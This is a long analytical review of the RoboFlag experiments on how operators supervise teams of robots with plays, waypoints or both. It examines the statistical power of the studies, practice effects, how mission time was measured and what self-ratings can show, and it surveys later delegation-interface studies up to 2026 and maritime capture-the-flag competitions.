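The 2006 experiment is usually no help here, because the red team always followed the mixed script, so there is no second opponent for comparison. But the operators also had no reason to wonder which posture red would take. They each played 75 games, and even without being told, most people would have worked out after a few that red would attack with some robots and defend with others.

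Operators with plays only were again slower than operators with waypoints only, even after the uncertainty about posture was gone. This suggests that such uncertainty was not the main reason for the 2004 results.

The comparison is weak evidence because it involves different people using different sets of interfaces, and because the 2006 teams were often unequal. It also doesn't rule out surprises within the game as the cause, since the mixed script may have produced as many in 2006 as in 2004.

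The September 2004 experiment provides a hint about those surprises. The advantage of flexible control shrank or disappeared with eight red robots on the field instead of four. If flexible control helped more as games became less predictable, one might expect the advantage to grow, because with eight robots more happens on the field, and more of it while the operator is looking elsewhere.

The group's workload explanation doesn't rule out the claim that flexible control helps mainly against unpredictable opponents. Perhaps unpredictability makes flexibility more valuable, workload makes it harder to use, and the second effect was larger. The claim would then be correct but of limited use, because a designer can rarely add surprises to a mission without also adding work.

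### The case for the claim

The 2004 operators did respond to the red team's posture. How much they used each play depended strongly on the combination of posture and interface (F(4,32) = 17.28, p < .01). The claim requires an interaction between interface and opponent, but this one was in which commands operators gave, not in how well the commands worked. The clearest shift also came from operators who had only plays.

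The workload ratings give a weaker hint. Plays alone felt easier than waypoints alone, except against the mixed opponent. But combined control felt the most demanding, so this is at most a reason to doubt plays.

The best argument for the claim, which doesn't depend on the statistics, is that people write plays in advance and can only provide for situations they thought of. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo make a similar point in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* about automation that switches on when a particular event occurs. Their example is an aircraft that activates all its defenses at the start of a certain attack sequence. This method fits current tactics well, but it can respond only to events that the planners anticipated.

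By this argument, a designer can write the right play against a fully predictable opponent, so the operator has nothing to correct and combined control only adds a choice. As the opponent becomes less predictable, more situations fall outside the plays, and an operator who can take over becomes more valuable. The argument is good and probably holds in general.

However, the argument is about what the designer could foresee, while the group's experiments hid the opponent's posture from the operator. An operator may know that red is going to defend and still have no play that gets past the defenders. Plays alone may also be enough for an operator who doesn't know red's posture, as long as there is a suitable play for each of the three possible postures. Announcing the posture would remove the operator's uncertainty without improving any of the plays.

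Furukawa sees two weaknesses in restricted interfaces, poor automation and unexpected events, and only the second involves unpredictability. If circle offense takes a poor route to the flag, it does so even against an opponent the operator knows well. Flexible control's whole advantage over plays only could come from making up for poor automation.

The RoboFlag experiments support only the modest claim that combined control beat plays alone, but did not beat waypoints alone, in games where operators were not told the red team's posture. The data do not show that this advantage came mainly from the opponent being unpredictable. The quality of the plays was more likely the main factor, with unpredictability mattering to the extent that it made the plays worse.

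### What it would take to find out

The experimenters could easily add the missing condition by repeating the March 2004 design with the opponent's posture announced before half of the games. Each operator would play 90 games instead of 45, which would take just under an hour and a half at the 2004 average of 58 seconds per game.

Finding enough operators would be harder. Judging from the average times and the F value for the interface, the 19-second saving had a standard error of about 6.5 seconds. If each half of the new experiment were as noisy as the original one, the difference between the two savings would have a standard error of about 9 seconds. With nine operators, the difference would have to be about 26 seconds, more than the whole saving in 2004, for the experimenters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference of 10 seconds would take around 60 operators.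 These figures are rough, and more games per person would somewhat reduce the number of operators needed.

Announcing the posture would also test only the operator's uncertainty. To test the designer's uncertainty, the experimenters would need some games in which the red team does something the plays weren't written for, and matching games in which it doesn't. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) planned a scenario that could serve as a model in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*. Parasuraman was a co-author of the paper, which describes the RoboFlag work as having "partially validated" delegation for a relatively simple task.

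In their scenario, one operator supervises two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter that clear a route of bombs ahead of a convoy. The experimenters insert failures such as an obstacle in the road, a loss of communication or a mechanical breakdown. Because they control when these happen, they could run the same mission with and without a failure, on both a fixed and a flexible interface, and see whether the flexible interface helps more when something goes wrong.

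## What the experimental designs could not show

In the group's experiments, operators never faced an opponent whose posture they knew. Few people took part, the games were short, there were few plays, and a fast defeat scored the same as a fast victory. Some of these limitations probably made flexible control look better than it is, while others hid possible benefits of plays.

### How small a benefit nine people can reveal

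Eighteen people played in 2003, nine in March 2004, and twelve in each of the 2005 and 2006 experiments. In March 2004 every operator used all three interfaces, so the comparison depends on how much each person's results changed from one interface to another and how much that change varied between people.

With nine people, the average change between two interfaces has a standard error of one third of the standard deviation of the individual changes. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the average change must exceed 2.31 standard errors, or 0.77 standard deviations. If the true change were exactly that size, the experiment would detect it only about half the time, because the observed average would fall below the threshold about as often as above it. The true change would have to be about 1.07 standard deviations to be detected four times in five.

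One unit was about 19.4 seconds of mission time, judging from the averages and the F value that Squire and colleagues report.

| Operators | Smallest true difference that passes four times in five | The same in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.07 units | 21 |
| 12 | 0.89 units | 17 |
| 18 | 0.70 units | 14 |
| 34 | 0.50 units | 10 |
| About 280 | 0.17 units | 3.25 |

Combined control's 19-second lead over plays only is close to the smallest effect that an experiment with nine operators can reliably detect. The measured lead may also be larger than the true one, because only a measured lead of about 15 seconds or more would have reached significance. If the true lead was ten seconds, for example, the experiment could have detected it only by overestimating it.

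Combined control finished 3.25 seconds ahead of waypoints alone, and confirming a lead that small would take the 280 operators in the last row. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 seconds behind to 18 seconds ahead, and an 18-second lead would be large in a game that lasts under a minute. This result therefore shows neither that combined control beats waypoints nor that the two are equal.

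Wins are even harder to compare. Excluding games against the defensive team, which nobody lost, operators played 90 games with each interface. Even if those games were independent, operators would have to win about 95 percent with one interface and 78 percent with another for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Each person played 15 games with each interface, which averaged out much of the luck in single games. If a person's games vary with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the average of 15 games has a standard deviation of 30/√15, or 7.7 seconds, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 11. The observed standard deviation of that difference was 19.4 seconds, so on this assumption most of the variation came from some people gaining more from an interface than others did, which extra games don't remove. A hundred games with each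 interface would have lowered the smallest detectable difference only from 21 seconds to about 18.

The 12 operators in the 2006 study were again slower with plays only than with waypoints only. This replication with new participants is a better reason to believe this particular result than any single significance test.

The nine operators of March 2004 were also young, with an average age of 24. People of that age may be unusually quick with a mouse, which would favor waypoints. The company Perceptronics Solutions (2007) cites the RoboFlag journal article for its statement that the benefit of adaptive over static automation is "well documented". These experiments are a narrow base for that statement, though the company adds that there is little research on people supervising unmanned vehicles.

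### Nine minutes of practice

In March 2004, each operator played nine practice games. At the average length of 58 seconds, that gave them under nine minutes of practice, or about three minutes per interface, so they must still have been learning while the group was measuring them.

Operators played all their games with one interface before moving to the next, so the effect of practice could be mistaken for a difference between interfaces. If each game made a player a third of a second faster, an interface used 15 games later would look five seconds faster, which is more than the gap between combined control and waypoints. Experimenters can cancel this effect by assigning three operators to each of three orders, so that every interface comes first, second and third equally often. Squire and colleagues do not report which orders they used.

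Balancing the order of the interfaces would still leave combined control at a disadvantage, because it takes longer to learn than waypoints alone. The 2006 experiment doesn't resolve this problem, because it also gave operators only 15 games with each of its five interfaces.

The comparison is fair for beginners, but a military buyer would care more about crews with months of training.

### A fast defeat counts as a fast game

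Squire and colleagues averaged the length of all games, won or lost. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a comparison. They cover ten games with each interface against an attacking opponent.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 8 | 5 |
| Average length of a won game | 40 s | 45 s |
| Average length of a lost game | 30 s | 15 s |
| Mission time | 38 s | 30 s |

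Operators with interface B win less often, take longer to win and lose sooner, yet their mission time is eight seconds better.

Averaging the times of only the won games would not fully fix this, because an interface that helped operators win the easy games but not the hard ones would have short winning times. A better measure is the share of all games that operators have won after 30 seconds, after 60 seconds and so on, since it never counts a quick loss as a success.

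The flaw had little effect on the main result of March 2004. Games against the defensive team, which nobody lost, made up almost 60 percent of all playing time, and the other games had too few losses to produce a 19-second gap. Suppose operators lost 25 of their 135 games with combined control and 15 with plays only, and each defeat ended 20 seconds sooner than a victory would have. The ten extra defeats would shorten the average game with combined control by 10 × 20 ÷ 135, or about 1.5 seconds. This is small compared with the 19-second gap, but it is nearly half of the 3.25-second lead over waypoints.

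If the researchers timed the 2006 experiment's games in the same way, its results are more likely to be misleading, because an operator who lost quickly would have looked efficient. The red team always followed the mixed script, so operators could lose any game, and they were outnumbered six robots to four in a third of the games.

### Few plays, and imperfect ones

The advantage of combined control over plays alone depends on which plays the operators had, and the experimenters chose three from a longer menu. Shankar and colleagues describe several of the others in RoboFlag 2.0. One makes a robot guard an area that the operator picks, which would have let an operator with only plays fill a particular gap in the defense. Another, called Destination, sends a robot to a point that the operator selects, which is the same as waypoint control. Steering a robot was therefore one of the plays on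 the menu, and the experimenters chose where to draw the line between manual and automated control.

Operators who had only plays could not steer the robots themselves, and their set of plays was small and clumsy. Their games were slower, but the experiments can't separate the effects of these two limitations. Better plays would have helped these operators catch up with those who had combined control, but might also have widened combined control's lead over waypoints alone, because operators would then have had plays worth delegating to. The data therefore don't show whether better plays would have strengthened or weakened the case for flexible control.

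Experimenters can separate the effect of automation from the effect of its errors. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes a decision aid that Rovira and colleagues tested in three versions, which gave a ranked list of all the options, the best three, or only the best one. Correct advice helped more as the list got shorter, while wrong advice did harm in all three versions. Averaging the results for correct and wrong advice would have combined the benefit with the harm. A similar RoboFlag experiment could make circle offense find the open side of the field in 80 percent of games for some operators and 60 percent for others.

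The group did not measure how bad the three plays were, and a designer would need to know that before applying the 19 seconds to another system. Testing imperfect plays was still defensible, because real plays will be imperfect too. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo themselves write that designers can rarely count on very reliable decision software.

### Were the buttons to blame?

Operators may also have found plays costly to use because of where the buttons were. The 24 people at Vanderbilt University who rated their awareness with three versions of the RoboFlag screen also rated how usable each version was, on scales from 1 to 7. Shankar, Jin and colleagues, in *Comparing the Usability of RoboFlag Interface Alternatives*, report these averages among others:

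| Question | RoboFlag 2.0 | First redesign | Second redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing a play | 2.75 | 6.33 | 6.54 |
| Logical arrangement of the plays | 3.63 | 6.17 | 6.46 |
| Ease of use | 3.17 | 5.38 | 5.67 |
| Adequate number of plays | 4.00 | 6.33 | 6.63 |
| Logical arrangement of the status panel | 4.71 | 5.37 | 5.50 |

The gain of more than 3.5 points in ease of choosing a play is very large, but some of it may not be due to the redesign, because everyone had learned the game on the old screen and rated it first. In the last two rows, ratings rose even where the feature being rated had not changed. The status panel was identical on the old screen and the first redesign, yet its rating rose by 0.66 points, probably because of practice or goodwill toward a tidier screen. The rating for the number of plays rose by more than two points, although all three screens had the same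 number. The researchers attributed that rise to the new grouping of the buttons. Most of the improvement in choosing plays probably came from the redesign, but the exact share can't be worked out from the ratings.

The old layout probably did not affect the RoboFlag results much. The 2003 experiment used version 2.0 but did not compare interfaces, so a bad menu could not have favored one over another. For the March 2004 experiment, Squire and colleagues' screenshot shows the plays in the top right corner, where the standard version has the game settings. Operators had only three plays to choose from, so finding the right button would have taken little time.

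The workload ratings also suggest that the extra workload of combined control is more likely to come from making decisions than from searching for buttons. If the buttons had been hard to find, operators who had only plays would have reported the highest workload, but they reported the lowest in two of the three postures.

The second redesign of the display could have made it easier for an operator with both waypoints and plays to keep track of the robots, because a robot's shape showed what type of play it was on. People rated the names and uses of the plays easier to recall with this version than with the first redesign, and the experimenters had the impression that people also played best with it. No experiment used this version to compare waypoints alone, plays alone and the two combined.

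### Opponents that never learn

RoboFlag was built for harder opposition than the experiments provided. Shankar and colleagues describe two teams, each with a human operator, and list delays, neutral bystanders and intelligent adversaries among the difficulties the system can create. The experiments used three fixed scripts for the red team.

Because the red team followed a script, an operator could find a trick that worked and repeat it. If going wide on the left beat the defensive team once, it would probably do so every time, and an operator with waypoints could repeat it in every game. This may have made waypoint control look better than it was. A human opponent would start to guard the left, and would also learn how blue's plays behave and attack when the guards circling the flag leave a gap. This should hurt fixed plays more than an operator who can improvise, so a learning opponent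 might have increased the value of flexible control. The script most weakens the conclusion that operators adapted well to the red team, because the red team never changed its behavior in response.

Scripting the opponents was well justified, because human opponents differ in skill and would have added noise that nine operators could not average out. A script that switched from defense to attack after 20 seconds in some games would have kept most of this experimental control and given the operators a change to respond to.

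### A minute with nothing else to do

Delegation frees people's attention for other tasks, but the RoboFlag operators had no task besides the game. An operator who assigned two robots to circle defense could spend the freed attention only on the other four. The experiments were therefore unlikely to reveal the main benefit of plays, and the finding that waypoints alone worked about as well as combined control may hold only for operators who can watch the game the whole time.

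The RoboFlag participants had no second task, but soldiers usually can't give robots their full attention. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expect soldiers to control vehicles while on the move and under fire, and report early results that their main duties, such as radio traffic and local security, severely limit how well they can supervise even one unmanned vehicle. A second task would have made RoboFlag more realistic and given the researchers another measure of workload. Kaber and Riley used one this way in a 1999 study where people had to find targets. Performance on the second task indicated how busy people were, and computer help based on that measure improved their performance on the main task.

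A second task could also make combined control less effective, because an operator answering the radio has less attention for choosing between waypoints and plays.

Game length matters for similar reasons. In a one-minute game, there is little time for a play's benefits to outweigh the effort of choosing it, and fuel and fatigue have little effect. Longer games were possible, since participants in the Vanderbilt study played for seven and a half minutes at a time.

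Operators also faced no penalty for losing a robot beyond having one fewer on the team. Sending a robot forward to draw off a defender is a good tactic in capture the flag, but few commanders would do it with an expensive aircraft. A penalty for each robot lost to a tag would have been easy to add, and it might have led operators to steer robots more closely or rely less on plays.

The group's comparison of plays alone with plays plus manual control has little bearing on armed vehicles. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo hold that people will always keep the power to override lethal systems, for safety, to avoid hitting their own side, and because a commander's goals change. A designer of such a system can't choose an interface that offers only plays, so the clearest result of March 2004, that operators did better with plays and manual control than with plays alone, concerns a choice this designer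 doesn't have. The designer still has to decide whether to add plays to manual control, and the group found no clear gain from doing so.

### Ratings instead of tests

The evidence that combined control reduced awareness and increased workload comes entirely from operators' own ratings. They gave both ratings after each game, when they knew whether they had won. An operator who had just lost the flag to an unseen attacker would naturally rate their awareness lower than one who had missed the same attacker but won.

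The group also condensed long questionnaires into single numbers from 0 to 100, which might seem to throw information away. The Vanderbilt data allow a check, because people there gave one overall awareness rating as well as the three ratings that combine into a calculated score. In their paper on awareness, Shankar and colleagues remark that for the old screen the overall rating (3.21) was much higher than the calculated one (0.71), while for the redesigns it was lower. But the two scales differ. The overall rating runs from 1 to 7, and the calculated score can run from −5 to 13. Converted to a common scale from 0 to 100, they nearly agree:

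| Screen | Overall rating | Calculated score |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFlag 2.0 | 37 | 32 |
| First redesign | 69 | 66 |
| Second redesign | 72 | 70 |

A single rating probably served the group about as well as the longer questionnaire, since the two agreed. But both recorded the same person's opinion, and both could be wrong about where the red robots were.

Self-ratings are easier to defend as a measure of workload than of awareness. Operators can misjudge what is happening on the field, but they are unlikely to be wrong about finding a game exhausting, and people tend to stop using an option that tires them. The higher workload under combined control is therefore a real drawback, even if no instrument would have detected it. The 11-point drop in awareness ratings is harder to interpret, because operators may have known less or only felt less sure of robots they were not steering themselves.

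## How later studies tested and used the RoboFlag result

Later authors mostly cite the RoboFlag experiments in a sentence or two, as evidence that operators do better when they can choose how much to delegate. Some claim more than the data support. A later test with simulated aircraft had much the same result as the March 2004 experiment. Plays helped with particular tasks, but adding them to manual control did not clearly improve overall performance.

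### How authors retold the result

*Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2006) began with the drawbacks of automation, which can give operators more work, require more training and weaken their grasp of the situation. In March 2004, operators with combined control had reported more work and less awareness than operators with waypoints alone.

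Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, wrote that flexible automation can bring benefits including better situation awareness, a more balanced workload and better overall performance. They were describing possible benefits in a review of the whole field, not summarizing RoboFlag, and the RoboFlag experiments provide little support for the list.

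In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo called the evidence preliminary and suggested ways to make it easier for operators to choose when to use automation. Software could let operators decide before a mission when automation will take over, so that they don't have to decide during the busiest minutes. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate does this for Army helicopter pilots. A system could also ask permission before it takes over a task, or warn that it will do so unless the operator objects. The RoboFlag interfaces did not let operators set rules for automation in advance. With that option, an operator could have specified before the game that any robot near the blue flag should start circle defense once a red robot came into view.

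Freedy and colleagues cite the 2005 journal article as a partial validation of delegation, which is fair. They also cite it as documenting the benefit of adaptive over static automation, but it can't show that benefit in the usual sense because RoboFlag had no system that changed the level of automation on its own.

They are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they name higher workload and slow task switching as likely problems and want tests in tactically realistic scenarios before anyone uses delegation in a battlefield system. Their proposed interface includes an on-screen assistant that suggests the next step, which might make choosing easier, and the operator can turn it off.

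*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of research on people working with AI systems, contains the clearest overstatement. It credits Playbook delegation with reducing workload "even in unpredictable" environments and cites the 2005 article for the claim about unpredictable environments. The only workload change that the article's abstract reports for the flexible interface is a small increase.

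The committee's sentence is partly defensible, because operators usually found plays alone less demanding than waypoints alone. The exception was when they faced the mixed red team, which was probably the hardest of the three to predict.

The National Academies committee also lists the effect of Playbook control on situation awareness as an open research question. This is a better reading of the evidence, since RoboFlag's awareness ratings were discouraging and relied on operators' own judgment. The committee also describes a review by Gloria Calhoun of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who found that adaptable automation generally did better than adaptive automation on workload, performance and user preference, but that few studies had compared them. RoboFlag instead compared a choice of commands with fixed commands.

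### Manual control and plays with simulated aircraft

The committee cites a 2009 study by Fern and Shively for lower workload. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) cite that study and a 2010 study by Shaw and colleagues as evidence that plays improve performance and workload compared with manual control or with automating one aircraft at a time, but their own experiment gave a less favorable result.

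Six pairs of young men who played video games at least ten hours a week took part. Each pair shared three or five simulated unmanned aircraft during eight-minute missions. One man watched the exit of a building in a city, and the other watched a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, fire on any military vehicle that acquired a gun, and answer chat messages.

In the manual condition, operators set each aircraft's route with waypoints and steered its camera by hand. The tools condition added three camera aids, such as one that pointed two cameras at the same spot. The playbook condition instead added three plays. The first watched chosen places, the second patrolled a road, and the third prepared an attack by locking the cameras on a target and readying the laser and the missile.

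Operators in the playbook condition still had to center a camera on each vehicle to mark it, so they were using a form of combined control. The experiment therefore repeats the RoboFlag comparison between combined and manual control, but it has no plays-only condition.

The operators also had much more practice than the RoboFlag operators. They had an hour of general practice and two practice missions with each interface, while the March 2004 operators had under nine minutes in all.

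| Average result | Manual | Tools | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles correctly fired on | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Civilian vehicles correctly marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to fire on an armed vehicle, city only | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

Fern and colleagues write in their abstract that the playbook condition performed better overall, but its lead of 4.6 percentage points over manual control was not statistically significant. The tools condition was clearly worse than both.

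Most of the small lead came from civilian vehicles. The numbers of military and armed vehicles varied between missions, but with middling numbers of each, a perfect mission was worth 500 points, so the lead was about 23 points. Operators with plays marked about 2.4 more of the 30 civilian vehicles than those with manual control. Each extra vehicle was worth seven points, five for marking it and two for avoiding the penalty for missing it, so civilian vehicles accounted for about 17 points of the lead. This gain makes sense because two of the three plays kept cameras on the places where vehicles appeared.

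The chat messages were the kind of second task that RoboFlag lacked. Operators with plays answered fewer messages than operators with manual control, though they should have answered more if plays free the operator's attention. They did answer faster, in 23.6 seconds on average compared with 28.4. Perhaps they gave the freed attention to the vehicles, which earned more points overall. Either way, plays did not improve performance on every task.

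The halved firing time in the city is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tools condition halved it too, although none of its aids helped with the weapons. The time analysis also used about half as much data as the accuracy analysis, presumably because an operator who never fires on a target has no firing time. Operators with the tools hit only a third of their targets, and those may have been the easy ones. RoboFlag's mission times had a similar weakness, since they could be short because the operator lost quickly.

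Operators did not seem to notice that the tools were hurting their performance. They rated the tools and the plays equally useful, at 6.75 out of 7, even though they scored 14 points lower with the tools than with no aids at all. This should worry designers who rely on users' opinions to decide which options to include.

Average workload ratings were near the middle of the scale in every condition and did not differ significantly. Plays did not measurably reduce these operators' workload, but they did not add the burden that the March 2004 operators reported either. Practice may be part of the reason. The pace may be too, since eight-minute missions leave more time to choose than one-minute games do.

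Operators scored higher with five aircraft than with three (61.7 against 55.2 percent), whichever interface they used. But two people shared the aircraft, so each had at most 2.5 on average. The experiment therefore can't show whether plays lose their advantage when one person controls eight vehicles, as flexible interfaces seemed to in September 2004.

### Who should change the level of automation?

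Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory compared adaptable automation with adaptive automation. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes a series of experiments in which people supervised simulated unmanned aircraft while doing several other tasks.

In one experiment, the software raised or lowered the automation of an image-analysis task in some missions according to how well the participant was doing. In other missions, participants changed the level themselves whenever they liked. With this control, they were slightly better at a separate task that required noticing changes, but slightly slower at analyzing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that deciding what to delegate keeps people alert but takes time. The RoboFlag experiments could not show the effect on alertness because they never tested whether operators noticed things.

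Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level of automation, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones preferred to approve each action. If the nine RoboFlag operators differed in the same way, a few unusually cautious ones could have noticeably changed how much the group used plays.

Another experiment raises doubts about how much good timing matters. The software changed the level of automation according to performance for one group and on a timetable for the other. The two groups, 24 people in all, did not perform significantly differently. A comparison this small could easily miss a real benefit, but some of the gains that researchers credit to well-timed automation may come from a change of pace.

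The result most relevant to RoboFlag came from an experiment in which participants assigned new photography jobs to the aircraft and then planned new routes to carry them out. The experimenters set the automation of each step to low or high. Participants completed both steps faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. A second experiment with a heavier workload also found better performance with similar levels on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the worse performance with mixed levels to people losing track of which level was in force.

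Combined control deliberately mixes levels of automation, with some robots running plays while others wait for the next waypoint. If operators lost track of what each robot was doing, that would explain both the higher workload and the lower awareness ratings in March 2004. The remedy would then be to show each robot's mode more clearly, as one of the Vanderbilt redesigns did with shapes, rather than offer fewer commands. The evidence is indirect because the level of automation differed between kinds of task in the Air Force experiments, but between robots doing the same kind of task in RoboFlag.

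### From joystick to spoken plays

The laboratory also worked with Miller on an interface that covers a wider range of control than RoboFlag did. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) aimed to give pilots all the flexibility that a supervisor has with well-trained staff, including the freedom to redirect and overrule them. The resulting concept, FLEX-IT, lets a pilot fly an aircraft by stick and throttle, start a play with a spoken command, or use a level of control in between.

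Ruff and Calhoun report encouraging ratings and comments from nineteen operators of unmanned aircraft who saw storyboards and a demonstration. Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control*, extended the concept to one person supervising several aircraft. In what appears to be the same evaluation, pilots and video game players used the interface for 90 minutes while thinking aloud. They found it promising but wanted it more flexible and easier to use. Neither evaluation compared the interface with a simpler one, so the evaluations show that operators liked the idea but not that it improved their performance.

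A smaller experiment tested one of the intermediate controls, called the "noodle". The pilot uses the stick and throttle to draw the aircraft's future path as a bendable line on the map, and the aircraft then flies it. Participants usually needed less than a minute to draw a path. The researchers estimated that drawing a path takes about 90 percent less attention than flying it by hand.

By the fanout formula that Crandall and colleagues used, drawing paths lets one pilot control many more aircraft. If a pilot spends one minute drawing a path that takes ten minutes to fly, nine minutes are free, and the formula gives 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 aircraft per pilot. This holds only if nothing happens during those ten minutes to make the path a bad one, and in RoboFlag something usually would.

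### Delegation in designs from 2026

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch applied research organization TNO, adapts an eight-level NASA scale of autonomy to uncrewed boats and names each level. It takes the word "delegation" partly from Miller's work. At the fifth level, "play delegation", the operator sets goals and constraints, the software picks a play, and the operator has a limited time to veto it. RoboFlag operators picked the play themselves, which is closer to the third level, where a person assigns tasks and the machine carries them out under close supervision.

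This change could remove the problem that hurt combined control in RoboFlag, because the operator no longer has to search for the right command. But the operator now has to judge the software's choice before time runs out, and people tend to accept advice that is usually right, as they did in Rovira and colleagues' experiment with decision aids.

Van Tuijn and colleagues built two interfaces. In one, the software proposed tasks and a person chose among them, while in the other it acted on the person's goals and the person could intervene only afterwards. Two naval experts used both in a scenario of rising urgency and had no clear preference. The researchers then designed a mixed version, in which the software gathers and interprets information largely on its own but waits for approval before any safety-critical action. Two more experts assessed it, and the researchers concluded that mixed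 levels of automation best reflect real operations.

Four experts' opinions are a reasonable start for a design but weak evidence for that conclusion. In the Air Force experiments, people did worse when linked tasks had different levels of automation, which is another reason for caution. Van Tuijn and colleagues list confusion about who is in control as one disadvantage of their mixed version. Only a performance test could show whether clear labels prevent this confusion.

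The German Aerospace Center is working on a similar problem for fighter pilots. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit display for a pilot who manages several escort drones, eight in the paper's example. A planning system monitors the mission and proposes alternatives when the current plan runs into trouble. In the example, a newly discovered missile battery threatens a planned strike on an airfield. The pilot compares two new plans by expected success and risk, and can adapt a plan if necessary.

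A RoboFlag operator had to notice that a play was failing before correcting it. Here, the planner alerts the pilot, which should help someone who is also flying an aircraft. However, the pilot may learn of a problem only if the planner detects it, though the display lets the pilot check the details at any time. Earlier simulator studies supported the design approach behind the display, but Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated the display itself with fighter pilots.

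### Capture the flag on the water

Capture the flag has moved from the screen to real boats. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes the history of the Aquaticus project, which began on the Charles River at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015. Until 2019, each team had two robots and two people in motorized kayaks, and the researchers mainly studied trust and levels of autonomy. The people played alongside their robots, so they saw the game very differently from a RoboFlag operator, who viewed the field from above on a screen.

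The project then moved to the United States Military Academy at West Point. In the fall 2023 competition, teams of two autonomous boats played each other without human teammates. Boats that followed hand-written rules beat boats that had learned to play by trial and error in simulation, using deep reinforcement learning.

The hand-written roles resemble RoboFlag's plays. The simplest defender circles its own flag whatever happens, while a better one chases any intruder until it tags the intruder or drives it off. The simplest attacker heads straight for the flag, while a better one avoids defenders on the way. In the most aggressive strategy, both boats attack until an opponent enters their half, then turn back to tag it. The programmers wrote this switch between attack and defense into the rules, so it took no operator time.

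One entry tried to work out the opponent's posture. Its boat waited in its own half to see whether the opponent crossed the middle, and after about two minutes without a crossing it treated the opponent as defensive. The boats are slow, so the times are not comparable with RoboFlag's, but the average RoboFlag game in March 2004 lasted half that time. A RoboFlag operator had to guess the red team's posture from much less evidence.

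Aquaticus would suit a new test of flexible control because its attacking and defending roles come in better and worse versions. Researchers could have one person on shore command the boats by waypoints, by roles or by both, and see how the advantage of having both options changes as the roles improve.

None of these later studies gave the same operators waypoints alone, plays alone and both together. The closest repetition of the March 2004 comparison is the group's own 2006 experiment.
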